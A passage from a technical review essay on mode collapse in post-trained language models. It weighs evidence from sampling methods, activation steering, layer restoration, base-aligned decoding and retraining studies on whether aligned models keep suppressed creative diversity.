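Schaeffer and colleagues then tested nine models, each before and after post-training, on grade-school maths, with 31 temperatures and up to six settings per sampler. They gave each sampler the same number of attempts at finding good settings and compared the best scores. Min-p matched the other samplers or did worse. After the original team pointed out that the prompts were in the wrong format for most models, min-p scored best on two of 12 models in a second run.

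According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the original team replied mainly with a new human study, which applied temperature before the cut instead of after it and used complete stories instead of short paragraphs. The team also added the missing ratings to a table. The revised *Turning Up the Heat* still reports that people preferred min-p. It defends comparing samplers at the same temperature by arguing that users typically choose a temperature and keep it.

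Both kinds of comparison are reasonable, but they answer different questions. A maths model usually scores best at a low temperature, where the samplers hardly differ, so comparing best scores reveals little about whether min-p helps at high temperatures. But someone who wants good stories gains nothing from min-p beating top-p at temperature 3 if both are worse there than at temperature 1. In the new human data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that where min-p beat the other samplers, its quality and diversity scores were worse than at a lower temperature.

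Neither side has much evidence about mode collapse. Participants in the new study apparently read one story per condition, so their diversity ratings can't show whether 30 separate stories would share a plot. The maths tests measure accuracy rather than diversity.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a later method in *Min-k Sampling*. It sorts the tokens by logit, finds the steepest drop, and discards every token below it. Each drop is divided by its position in the list, so early drops count most. The method applies temperature afterwards, so temperature doesn't affect which tokens are kept. They report better text than with earlier samplers, even at extreme temperatures. To test creative writing, they had a model judge 500 outputs against text produced by always choosing the most probable token.

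Min-k protects quality by ruling out many possible next words. In another example from Nguyen and colleagues, a passage about a sword fight stops after "The battle that ensued", and the next word is "was" with a probability of 70.3%, "lasted" with 9.5% and "between" with 6.2%. With these probabilities, min-k would keep only "was" at any temperature. Beating the most probable text is evidence of good writing, but it doesn't show that the winning stories differ from each other.

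### Good tokens far down the list

All of these samplers rely on good tokens ranking above bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They had Qwen3.5-35B start a very short story with "In", forced it to continue with a token from some point in its ranking, and let it finish with the most probable token at every step. A judge model then scored the story out of 10.

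The top-ranked token, "2045", led to a story about the last library on Earth, which scored 10. The token at rank 507, which completed the word "Inebriated", and "Darth", at rank 35,007, also led to stories that scored 10. But the token at rank 208 turned "In" into the misspelling "Ineeded", and the one at rank 508 was Chinese. Any cutoff strict enough to exclude "Ineeded" therefore also excludes "Inebriated".

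Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of order calibration. Larger models did slightly better on average, but not reliably when the test required 80% of the admitted tokens to be good. The scoring was strict, since anything below 9 counted as bad, including a readable sentence about a clock ticking backwards. The judge agreed with human raters about 81% of the time. Some of the mixing may therefore be an artefact of the scoring, but misspellings and stray Chinese characters are real errors.

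They also describe a failure of *shape* calibration, in which a few good tokens have nearly all the probability, the other good tokens have very little, and a long tail of bad ones follows. Raising the temperature then makes bad tokens more likely before it evens out the good ones. They prove a limit for an idealized model that ranks the good tokens first and whose probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If nearly all the output has to be acceptable, each position with a real choice at least halves the effective share of acceptable responses, so ten such positions leave less than 0.1%. The limit compares the model with one that gives every acceptable response the same probability, and a base model would fall short of that too.

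The two failures don't always occur together. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, the states' tokens ranked first. Ordinary samplers still did poorly because they cut off the ranking in the wrong place, but a sampler given the number of valid tokens at each step scored perfectly on validity and diversity. For that task, the variety was clearly suppressed rather than destroyed, because the model supplied all the names and the sampler was given only a count.

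For open-ended requests, the researchers built a sampler that used the judge to remove bad tokens during the first two steps and then let the model continue normally. For the other samplers, they used the best settings that kept at least 80% of the output acceptable.

| Sampler | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|
| Judge removes bad tokens in the first two steps | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
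| Top-p | 0.25 |
| Temperature only | 0.25 |

The scores have margins of 0.11 to 0.15, so the order of the samplers is uncertain. If the top sampler's gain is real, it is moderate evidence of suppression, because the same weights produced more varied text when something else picked acceptable first words. However, a random low-probability word also gives the model a little outside information. A model that has to continue from "Darth" will write about *Star Wars* whether or not it would have generated that subject on its own.

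The study leaves open which training stage is responsible for these problems, and names pre-training, instruction tuning, preference optimization and safety training as candidates.

### How much choice is left

Yang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that temperature has little effect on aligned models because post-training leaves few plausible tokens to choose from. They measured a branching factor of 1.2 at the start of some aligned responses. This is equivalent to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95.5% and 4.5%, and min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would remove the second token at temperature 1.

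They used science and maths exam questions to test how much sampling settings matter. Moving from a cautious setting (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9) to plain sampling at temperature 1 lowered the base Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%, but the aligned version's only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The difference between base and aligned models was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, where the base model lost 31% of its accuracy and the aligned model 20%. That 20% loss fits poorly with their summary that sampling settings barely affect aligned models. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of variety, because an aligned model could word its reasoning differently each time and still reach the same answer.

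The effect is weaker for stories. Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor in open models with several kinds of preference training. It was 4.05 in the base model, 2.35 after SFT and about 2.2 after either DPO or PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. SFT accounts for most of the narrowing, as it does in Olmo 3's stories.

Over 200 tokens, a branching factor of 2.2 still corresponds to more than $10^{67}$ equally likely stories, so a shortage of choices can't be the whole reason that aligned models repeat their plots. Many of the remaining choices presumably affect only the wording, and a higher temperature adds more such choices along with the useful ones. This would also explain how the Olmo 3 stories became more varied in wording while their meanings converged.

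### Temperature with different prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of temperature and prompting method on poems written by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, using direct prompting, list prompting and verbalized sampling (VS). VS gave the best balance of diversity and quality in both models, and changing the temperature could improve that balance further. Temperature and VS therefore seem to add different kinds of variety, and a writer can use both.

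For Gemini, quality varied by less than a point and a half across all the methods and temperatures, so the test never reached settings extreme enough to ruin its poems. Because neither company has released the base version of its model, the sweep can't show how much of the base model's diversity a higher temperature recovers.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test of min-p on two open models. They report that raising the fraction from 0 to 0.1 increased diversity and slightly reduced quality. A higher fraction leaves fewer tokens to choose from, so it should have the opposite effect, and they don't comment on the discrepancy. VS again did better than the other prompts, but the discrepancy makes the test poor evidence about min-p itself.

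### Unusual openings, familiar stories

Even when sampling produces an unusual opening, the rest of the story may return to familiar material, as it does in examples from Banayeeanzade and colleagues. One story opened with "In Eco-Station 42", which began with a token at rank 10,002, and went on to describe the last human watering a single glowing fern. Another opened with "In Darth Vader's castle" and went on to describe a tiny droid watering a single glowing flower. The last human was named Elara, as was a little girl in another of the stories. A woman named Elara also disappears in all three of the direct-prompting stories that Zhang and colleagues give as examples.

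The model finished each of these stories by choosing the most probable token at every step, which encourages repetition. But Yang and colleagues saw a related pattern with ordinary sampling. When they replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. This happened in base models as well as aligned ones, so preference optimization can't be the only cause. The branching factor doesn't measure whether the text returns to the same ideas. In Janus's experiments with text-davinci-002, however, edited replies drifted back to their old endings, which suggests that this can happen.

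Changing course late is also risky. Yang and colleagues took a reasoning model's answers to exam questions, kept the first 25 or the first 200 tokens, and sampled new continuations. Accuracy dropped in both cases, and more sharply when they kept 200 tokens. They recommend branching early, while the model still has alternatives. A story has no single right answer, but a sudden turn halfway through could still contradict what came before.

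An original plot may need several unlikely choices in a row. Suppose it depends on five choices, each between a standard option with a probability of 95.5% and an unusual one with a probability of 4.5%. At temperature 1, all five unusual options would occur together in about one in 5.4 million stories. Temperature 2 would raise this to about one in 5,500, but it would also make unlikely tokens more probable throughout the rest of the story.

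A prompt can shift all five choices at once. If a model has written two stories about old bears in forests and is asked for a different one, a bear with an office job becomes more likely, along with the commute, colleagues and tax returns that go with the job. Temperature can't coordinate the choices this way because it flattens each token's probabilities separately. Failing to recover variety through sampling is therefore only weak evidence that the variety is lost. It shows that changing the sampling settings doesn't easily bring variety back, but an aligned model, without any change to its weights, produced the bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle.

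## Interventions on activations and weights

Sampling settings act only after the model has computed its probabilities. Anyone who has a model's files can intervene earlier by changing its activations while it writes or by editing its weights. Some of these methods use only the aligned model, so any usable variety they bring out was only suppressed. But most of the good results for creative writing come from methods that also use the base model, so they are little evidence of what the aligned model kept.

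### How activation steering works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, called the activations, and adds its own vector to it. Activation steering adds one more vector at a chosen layer while the model generates text.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a common way to find such a vector. It starts with pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. For honesty, a pair could be the question "Is the sky often blue?" followed once by "yes" and once by "no". A program runs the model on both texts, records the activations at one layer, and averages the differences over $n$ pairs:

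$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector, $x_i$ the prompt, $y_i^{+}$ the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_i^{-}$ the answer that doesn't. During generation, the program adds $\lambda s$ to the activations at the same layer, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. For creative writing, each pair could be an unusual story and a conventional one on the same premise.

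Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation of why this might bring out suppressed behaviour. They describe a model's output as depending on how probable it makes some concept $c$, such as a persona, given the prompt $x$:

$$\log\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(\text{not } c \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(\text{not } c)} + \log\frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid \text{not } c)}$$

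Examples in the prompt change the last term, while steering changes the term before it in proportion to the strength of the steering vector. This account closely predicted the answers of the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. The tests used mostly yes-or-no questions about personas, including moral nihilism, which post-training discourages. Steering made such answers more likely without any new training, so the behaviour was only suppressed.

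The same formula suggests why one vector may not be enough for variety. Suppose an aligned model answers 1% of requests for a coffee joke with an absurd joke. Steering that adds 4.6 to the log-odds raises this to 50%, and doubling the strength raises it to 99%. The jokes are most varied at 50%, because by 99% one dominant kind of joke has replaced another.

### Pushing parallel answers apart

Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, avoid this problem by giving every response its own vector. Their method, STARS, works as follows:

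1. The model starts $N$ responses to the same prompt in parallel.
2. Before each new token, a program collects the activations of all $N$ responses at one layer.
3. It computes $N$ steering vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, that spread the activations apart.
4. It adds one vector to each response's activations, and the model generates the next tokens.

STARS measures the spread by volume. For two responses, this is the area of the parallelogram that their activation vectors form. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 give an area of 0.44, and with a cosine of 0.4 the area is 0.92. For $N$ responses, with the activations as the columns of $H$ and the steering vectors as the columns of $V$, the volume is

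$$\sqrt{\det\left((H+V)^{\top}(H+V)\right)}, \qquad V^{\top}V = \alpha I$$

The condition on the right fixes the lengths and the right angles. Mathematicians call the set of matrices that satisfy it a Stiefel manifold, hence the name. A full search of this set at every token would take too long, so STARS begins with random directions at right angles to all the current activations and takes a single step towards a larger volume. This comes within about 2% of the full search's result in about 3% of the time.

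The directions are partly random, and the calculation uses no information about what a different answer would be about. The rest of the model turns the directions into text, so if the text is good, its ideas come from the aligned model.

Zhu and colleagues first had two small models write 20 software tests for each program in a set. They measured coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs. The table shows the results at temperature 1.0 with the stronger of two steering settings.

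| | Ordinary sampling | STARS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B: lines covered | 5.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B: tests with valid syntax | 89.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B: tests that run without errors | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B: lines covered | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B: tests with valid syntax | 18.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B: tests that run without errors | 11.9% | 41.9% |

Coverage rose sharply, but it is an indirect measure of variety. With a single test per program, Qwen3's coverage was 57% with ordinary sampling and 82% with STARS, so most of the gain didn't depend on combining different tests. Steering apparently moved Qwen3 away from writing broken tests, which is useful but different from adding variety to answers that were already good. For Gemma, steering increased syntax errors.

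The second task was to suggest scientific ideas from a keyword. GPT-4.1 mini rated sets of four ideas on several criteria, including a score out of 10 for the number and diversity of ideas. At temperature 0.2, STARS raised this score from 2.7 to 5.1 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 3.3 to 4.0 in a Llama model of the same size. Feasibility, clarity and originality hardly changed. However, raising the temperature to 1.0 without STARS helped the Qwen model slightly more than steering at 0.2, giving a score of 5.4. Adding STARS at temperature 1.0 raised it to 5.8.

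Zhu and colleagues found modest evidence that small aligned models can produce more ideas than they usually do. They did not test stories, poems or jokes, and they did not compare the aligned models with base models.

### Steering towards creativity

There is little evidence on steering for creative writing. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the most substantial study. The closest earlier work it cites, from 2024, showed an improvement with one model, one task and one human judge.

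CreativityNeuro changes weights instead of activations, and it uses no training, example answers or information from the base model. It runs the aligned model on pairs of short instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the size of the activations it receives and adding up the results over all tokens. It then picks the weights that score highly on the creative instructions but not on the others, and multiplies them by a constant above 1.

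Schapiro and colleagues first asked models to name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. On average, six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters scored at the 94.1st percentile of human scores with CreativityNeuro, and at the 87.9th with a prompt that asks for creativity. Ordinary activation steering did about as well as CreativityNeuro (93.9) when the vector was built from the model's own high- and low-scoring word lists, but no better than prompting when it was built from instructions alone.

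The two methods differed on two less artificial tasks, suggesting new uses for objects such as a brick and designing a game-show challenge. In a study with 720 human raters, CreativityNeuro raised originality by about 0.4 standard deviations in both tasks. Its effect on overall creativity in the game-show task was smaller, at 0.24. Activation steering gave no reliable improvement in either task. The suggested uses became less useful as they became more original, which Schapiro and colleagues regard as a normal trade-off for novelty. They also report less mode collapse in all three tasks.

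This counts as evidence of suppression under the definitions used here, because the method requires neither new training nor base-model weights. It did have some outside help, since the researchers chose the best settings for each model by its score on the word test. The result may not extend to stories with plots, which are very different from a paragraph about a game show. The study also doesn't show whether the original ideas existed before post-training.

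### Why a failed vector shows little

If a steering vector for "unusual stories" didn't work, that would not show that the aligned model had no unusual stories left, because steering vectors can be unreliable. Braun and colleagues built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, an aligned model, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The vectors worked on average, but they made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%.

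Steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated along the vector's direction. It also worked better when the difference between the two texts pointed in a similar direction for every pair, because differences that pointed in many directions partly cancelled when averaged, leaving a vector that described none of them well.

Unusualness may well be a case of this second kind. A bear who works as a tax accountant and a ghost who is afraid of the living both depart from the stock story, but in different ways. Novelty also depends on what other people have written, so it may not correspond to any one direction in the activations. A vector could therefore fail because there is no single direction to find, even if the model can write both stories. This explanation fits the results of Schapiro and colleagues, whose word-list vector failed on the other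 tasks even though CreativityNeuro got more original answers from the same models.

Braun and colleagues tested only one old model, and only on multiple-choice questions. But steering vectors failed often enough even in those simple conditions that one vector's failure to restore diversity in story writing would be very weak evidence that the diversity had been lost.

### Putting base-model layers back

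*Not All Layers Need Tuning* instead introduces Selective Layer Restoration, which replaces consecutive layers in a post-trained model with the same layers from the base model. The hybrid has the same size and speed as the post-trained model and needs no further training.

The researchers chose the layers using a task in which quality and diversity are easy to compute. They asked each hybrid for a random digit or letter within limits, such as a whole number from 0 to 5. Quality was the total probability of the valid answers, and diversity was the entropy over those answers, which is highest when all are equally likely. They tried every possible run of layers and kept the one with the highest entropy among those with quality at least 90% of the post-trained model's. The search took 30 to 60 minutes per model on one GPU.

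The selected layers were 12 to 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 17 to 27 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

The hybrids then wrote 32 responses to each of 100 joke, 100 poem and 100 story prompts, using min-p sampling at temperature 1. For comparison, another hybrid used a weighted average of all the weights in the two models, with the proportions also chosen using the random-character task. The table shows the mean pairwise distance, followed in brackets by a quality score from Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 15 for jokes and out of 200 for poems and stories.

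| | Aligned model | Averaged weights | Restored layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, jokes | 0.251 (12.6) | 0.299 (12.1) | 0.332 (12.8) |
| Llama, poems | 0.144 (79.0) | 0.153 (75.9) | 0.240 (75.4) |
| Llama, stories | 0.274 (93.4) | 0.297 (87.8) | 0.366 (90.8) |
| Gemma, jokes | 0.208 (12.0) | 0.190 (11.6) | 0.294 (11.5) |
| Gemma, poems | 0.127 (104.3) | 0.143 (99.8) | 0.171 (100.5) |
| Gemma, stories | 0.294 (122.6) | 0.326 (117.5) | 0.364 (117.7) |

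Restoring layers increased diversity by 24% to 67%, while the scores for poems and stories fell by 3% to 5%. Averaging the weights increased diversity less and lowered the scores by about as much. The table omits the third model, Qwen2.5 7B, because its published diversity scores for poems and stories are identical to three decimals under all three methods, which is probably a copying error.

The examples are less impressive than the numbers, because the restored model repeats itself less but its material is still very familiar. Asked for a joke three times, the aligned Llama always told the one about a man who asks a librarian for books on Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat. The restored model told that joke once, then one about a fake noodle ("an impasta") and one about atoms making everything up. Its stories were about a stranger in a small town, a sea captain and a girl named Emily,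 whereas the aligned model's three stories were all about a girl named Luna.

Raising the temperature added to the effect of restoring layers. For Llama's stories, the aligned model's diversity rose from 0.274 to 0.314 with a temperature of 1.5, to 0.366 with restored layers, and to 0.406 with both. The judge also gave stories higher scores at the higher temperature, perhaps because its criteria include surprise.

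The researchers combined layer restoration with verbalized sampling (VS) only on questions with many correct answers, such as naming a national park. The table gives the share of correct answers that appeared at least once in 128 responses.

| | Aligned | Aligned with VS | Restored layers | Restored layers with VS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 20% | 37% | 46% | 64% |
| Gemma | 10% | 19% | 31% | 36% |

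The aligned models may not have lost the answers that only the base layers brought out. Even the aligned Llama without VS found 33% of them when the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5, so how many it finds depends a lot on how people use it. The combination might also work for stories, but no one has tested that.

### Local damage or diluted post-training

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* suggests that mode collapse occurs in particular layers. A less interesting explanation is that restoring any part of the base model undoes some post-training, and that the middle layers are the ones that matter least to how well a model works.

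The choice of layers matters. On the questions with many answers, restoring the first six layers of Llama left coverage at 20%. Restoring the last six raised it to 27%, but the share of correct responses fell from 99% to 90%. Restoring the middle six raised coverage to 46%, with 97% of responses correct. Gemma showed the same pattern.

That isn't enough to locate the damage. Post-training may have changed the first layers very little, in which case restoring them would have little effect whatever their role. The last layers are closest to the choice of token, so replacing them could disturb the format of an answer more than its content. On the random-character task, restoring more layers from the same starting point steadily increased diversity and reduced validity, as expected from dilution.

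Weight averaging seems to provide evidence against simple dilution. According to the paper's formula, the averaged Llama was 85% base model, yet its poems were hardly more varied than the aligned model's. Restoring six layers had a much larger effect. But so small a gain from averaging is surprising if the model was 85% base. If the paper reversed the two shares, the averaged model was mostly the aligned one, and the comparison is only weak evidence about dilution.

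The published results for Qwen don't help settle the question. The search selected layers 12 to 27, more than half of the model. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0, so these are also its last 16 layers, which the researchers tested separately as a control. The two tests should have given the same result, but the paper reports 98% correct responses for one and 70% for the other, so at least one set of layers must be misreported.

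So the middle layers probably contribute more to the narrowing than the first layers, at least in Llama and Gemma. A useful further test would be to put the *post-trained* layers 12 to 17 into the base Llama. If those layers alone cause the narrowing, the base model's stories should become more alike. If they don't, the narrowing depends on changes throughout the model that work together.

Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows that most of a post-trained model can work with more varied choices. The 26 layers of Llama that kept their post-trained weights still turned those choices into stories that the judge rated almost as highly as before.

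### Switching models in mid-sentence

Another way to use the base model is to run it alongside the aligned model without changing either model's weights. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* uses a rule to decide which model supplies the next token. In the best version, the aligned model supplies the token if its first choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model supplies it when the probability of its top token is below a set threshold, because a low top probability means that several continuations are plausible. The aligned model supplies the remaining tokens. The program switches models only between words, and raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text.

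The base Llama 3 8B gave more varied but lower-quality answers than the aligned version. In ten answers to each of a set of open-ended requests, the base model gave 8.1 different kinds of answer on average, compared with 2.6 for the aligned version. A reward model scored the quality of the base model's answers at 1.3 and the aligned version's at 7.6.

Four expert annotators compared the combination with the aligned model on two sets of requests. They found the combination's answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons on the first set and 64% on the second, and more creative in 80% and 62%. They rated its quality higher, at 4.0 out of 5 against 2.8 on the first set and 3.8 against 3.4 on the second, although automatic quality scores were almost equal. The annotators agreed well about quality but only modestly about diversity.

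Results on automatic measures are less one-sided. The researchers varied each method's settings and counted how often it gave the best trade-off between diversity and quality. The combination provided 33% of the best trade-offs, and the aligned model at various temperatures provided 39%. On measures of meaning alone, the combination led 41% to 29%. The paper attributes the aligned model's advantage on word-based measures to the long, poor texts it produces at high temperatures.

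Switching between models doesn't produce the variety without the base model. In a control experiment, applying the same switching rule to two aligned models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 11B, gave almost no benefit. The measured range of good trade-offs was 0.47 for the base-aligned pair, 0.01 for the aligned pair, and 0.20 for the aligned model alone.

The base model contributes most at the start of a response and less as the text goes on, which fits Yang and colleagues' advice to branch early. In long stories, the combination produced more varied turning points and emotional intensity than the aligned model at similar quality. But quality there was measured by how predictable the text was, which can't identify a dull story and penalises surprising ones. With high thresholds, one of the models would also sometimes end a text too soon.

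### Which training stage these methods undo

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) also use a base model to guide its instruction-tuned version during generation. They report that this method, which they call conformative decoding, usually increased the diversity of stories while maintaining or improving their quality.

Unlike most of the work in this section, their study also includes models saved after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. As mentioned earlier, they found that diversity dropped most at DPO. They tested OLMo and OLMo 2, which wrote 50 stories for each of 53 prompts. Yang and colleagues found a different pattern in OLMo 2 7B, where SFT reduced the branching factor twice as much as DPO did.

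The prompts may explain part of the difference. Peeperkorn and colleagues began each of the 50 requests with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, to make sure that base models wrote stories. If SFT mainly narrows how a model starts a story, human openings would hide much of that effect and make DPO look more important. The openings also add some variety, so the stories are probably more diverse than those the models would have written unaided. The two studies also used different measures, one of next-token choices and the other of finished stories.

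Restoring layers, averaging weights and switching models all compare the base model with the fully post-trained one. Replacing six of Llama's layers with base layers makes its poems more varied, but it removes the effects of SFT and preference optimization in those layers together. The same experiments would be more informative with a model such as Tulu 3 or Olmo 3, whose developers have published the intermediate versions. Researchers could put layers from the SFT version into the DPO version, which would undo only the changes from preference optimization in those layers. If the poems then became as varied as they were after SFT, those layers would account for DPO's effect on the model's default output. Any remaining gap to the base model would have to come from SFT.

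## Retraining experiments: how easily variety comes back

New training can make almost any model more varied, so a gain in variety is weak evidence about how much variety the model had kept. Retraining is more informative in two cases. If a repetitive model becomes varied in ways that the new examples didn't demonstrate, the variety was probably in its weights already. If researchers change only one stage of post-training and the narrowing doesn't happen, the usual form of that stage was at least partly responsible.

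### Uncovering and teaching

Suppose an aligned model tells only the police-report joke about coffee, and someone fine-tunes it on 500 other coffee jokes. If it then tells varied coffee jokes, it may have learned them from the fine-tuning. That could happen even if post-training had erased every other coffee joke it knew.

Now suppose the 500 jokes are all about the weather, and the model's coffee jokes become varied anyway. Jokes about rain contain nothing about lattes in therapy, so the training has probably uncovered something that was already there. (It may have uncovered a general ability to think of less obvious jokes, rather than the particular jokes that the base model used to tell.)

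Under the definition used here, variety counts as lost if restoring it takes any new training. But the loss is much milder if the training only uncovers variety the model still has, because a better prompt might bring that out too.

Many retraining studies plainly teach the model something new rather than restore variety it already had. Fortier and colleagues had to repeat the sandwich metaphor five to seven times before their model used it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) further trains a base model on a collection of creative writing chosen for its variety, then applies reinforcement learning. That may be a good way to build a story writer, but the variety comes from the collection.

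### Fine-tuning on survey answers

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests whether training a repetitive model on enough human answers makes its answers as varied as people's. The researchers used LoRA to train each of four instruction-tuned models on individual answers to three opinion surveys. Two models came from Google's Gemma series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series, and all had 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex and education, then asked a question with lettered options.

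Their measure is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If answer $a$ has probability $p_a$, this is

$$C(p) = \sum_a p_a^2$$

The ratio is the model's value divided by the value for real respondents. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices as people. The table shows the median ratios for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

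| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest value at any training size | With all 4.7 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |

With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. For the General Social Survey, 3,000 examples is about eight answers per question.

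A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a model gives the right answers, because a 70/30 split and a 30/70 split have the same value of $C$. But the answers also moved closer to the survey results, with the median TV distance falling from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The gains held for respondents whose answers were not in the training data, though the models had trained on other people's answers to the same questions. Because this training taught the models how people answer, the result can't show whether the original models had kept any knowledge of how opinions vary.

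The last row is the most surprising. Qwen3.5 2B started out about as varied as people, and a small amount of fine-tuning on real people's answers made it much more repetitive. Chance can do this even when the examples are a fair sample. If a question has ten equally popular answers, two people agree 10% of the time. A model that exactly copied the answers of five random people would agree with itself 28% of the time on average, because five people can give at most five of the ten answers. With 100 people, the figure would be about 11%. SFT data usually contain one answer per request, so this could be part of how SFT narrows a model, although a real model also learns from similar requests.

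Fine-tuning can also reduce diversity that is too high. In a second experiment, the same models learned from people's solutions to programming problems, and the researchers compared the structure of the programs. The ratio for Gemma 3 4B fell from 1.64 to 0.97, while the ratio for Qwen3.5 2B rose from 0.74 to 0.92. (Only 43% of that Qwen model's programs were valid Python beforehand, and the comparison leaves out the rest.)

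The paper proves that a model close enough to its target must have nearly the right diversity:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

Here $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ is the model's. Since $C$ is never above 1, the result is informative only when the KL divergence is below 1. The divergences at each token add up over a whole text, so a 500-token story would need an average below 0.002 per token. The theorem is useful for survey answers but of little use for stories, which the experiments didn't include.

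### Spectrum Tuning

A better test of whether retraining uncovers suppressed variety would train a model on one set of tasks and measure its variety on others. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Spectrum Tuning*. They collected more than 90 tasks with many acceptable answers, including opinions, poems in a given format and random draws from probability distributions. A training sequence usually described a task, then listed many answers to it in random order. They trained the model to predict only the answers.

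The model must predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones to infer what kind of answer to expect. Training was a single pass over about 38,800 sequences.

To measure variety, the researchers created 22 tasks whose answers a program could check, and sampled 100 responses to each. They counted the different correct responses, so repetition and nonsense did not raise the count. The table gives averages over Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three kinds of prompt.

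| Model | Description only | Three examples | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Aligned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Base, after Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Aligned, after Spectrum Tuning | 33.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

The last row matters most here because it starts from aligned models. Most of the study trains base models, which can't show what an aligned model kept. When the aligned models were given only a description, the same training nearly tripled the number of different correct answers they produced and brought them to 91% of the level reached from base weights. If post-training had erased most of the other answers, the aligned models should have been a much worse starting point.

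The pattern was similar on seven datasets, mostly of human opinions, that were not used in training. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far each model's probabilities were from the real distribution. The average was 0.083 for the base models, 0.228 for the aligned models, and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning from either starting point.

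This is good evidence that retraining uncovers variety the models already had, with some reservations. The broad collection of training tasks may have taught the models some of the answers. Spectrum Tuning also replaces the chat format with its own, and *The Price of Format* found that dropping the chat template increases diversity without any training. The main reservation is that the 22 tasks have answers a program can check, which excludes most stories and jokes.

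Sorensen and colleagues tested open-ended requests only with a Gemma model trained from base weights. That model gave a greater number of different valid answers than the base and aligned versions on one set of 100 requests. On a second set, where many requests had exact requirements such as a word limit, it did no better than the base model.

They also tested what causes the narrowing by training base models in the same format on 3,900 sequences from ordinary tasks that test knowledge and ability. With three examples in the prompt, these models gave 21.2 different correct answers, down from 37.2 before this training and almost the same as the fully aligned models. Base models trained on an equally small set of the varied tasks gave 35.5. So supervised training on the wrong kind of data can cause much of this narrowing without any preference optimization. When the prompt also included a description,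 the drop was smaller, from 44.2 to 39.5.

### Changing preference optimization

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed DPO to give more weight to pairs of stories in which the preferred one is unusual. Their training data came from a Reddit forum where several people write stories for the same premise and readers vote on them. Ordinary DPO weights every pair equally. Their version multiplies each pair's loss by $\delta_w$, the preferred story's average distance from the other stories written for that premise, which they call its deviation.

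With perfect training, this weight would act like an addition to the reward. Suppose readers prefer story $a$ to story $b$ with probability $p$. Ordinary DPO aims for a reward difference of $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. The weights turn that into

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} + \log \frac{\delta_a}{\delta_b}$$

so each story gains $\log \delta$ in reward, and the ideal distribution becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \delta(y)^{1/\beta}$$

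At $\beta = 0.1$, if one story has 20% more deviation than another, its probability relative to the other's rises about sixfold. This bonus directly counters typicality bias, which multiplies the probabilities by $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. It can also more than cancel that bias, because unusual stories get the bonus whether or not the reference model underproduced them.

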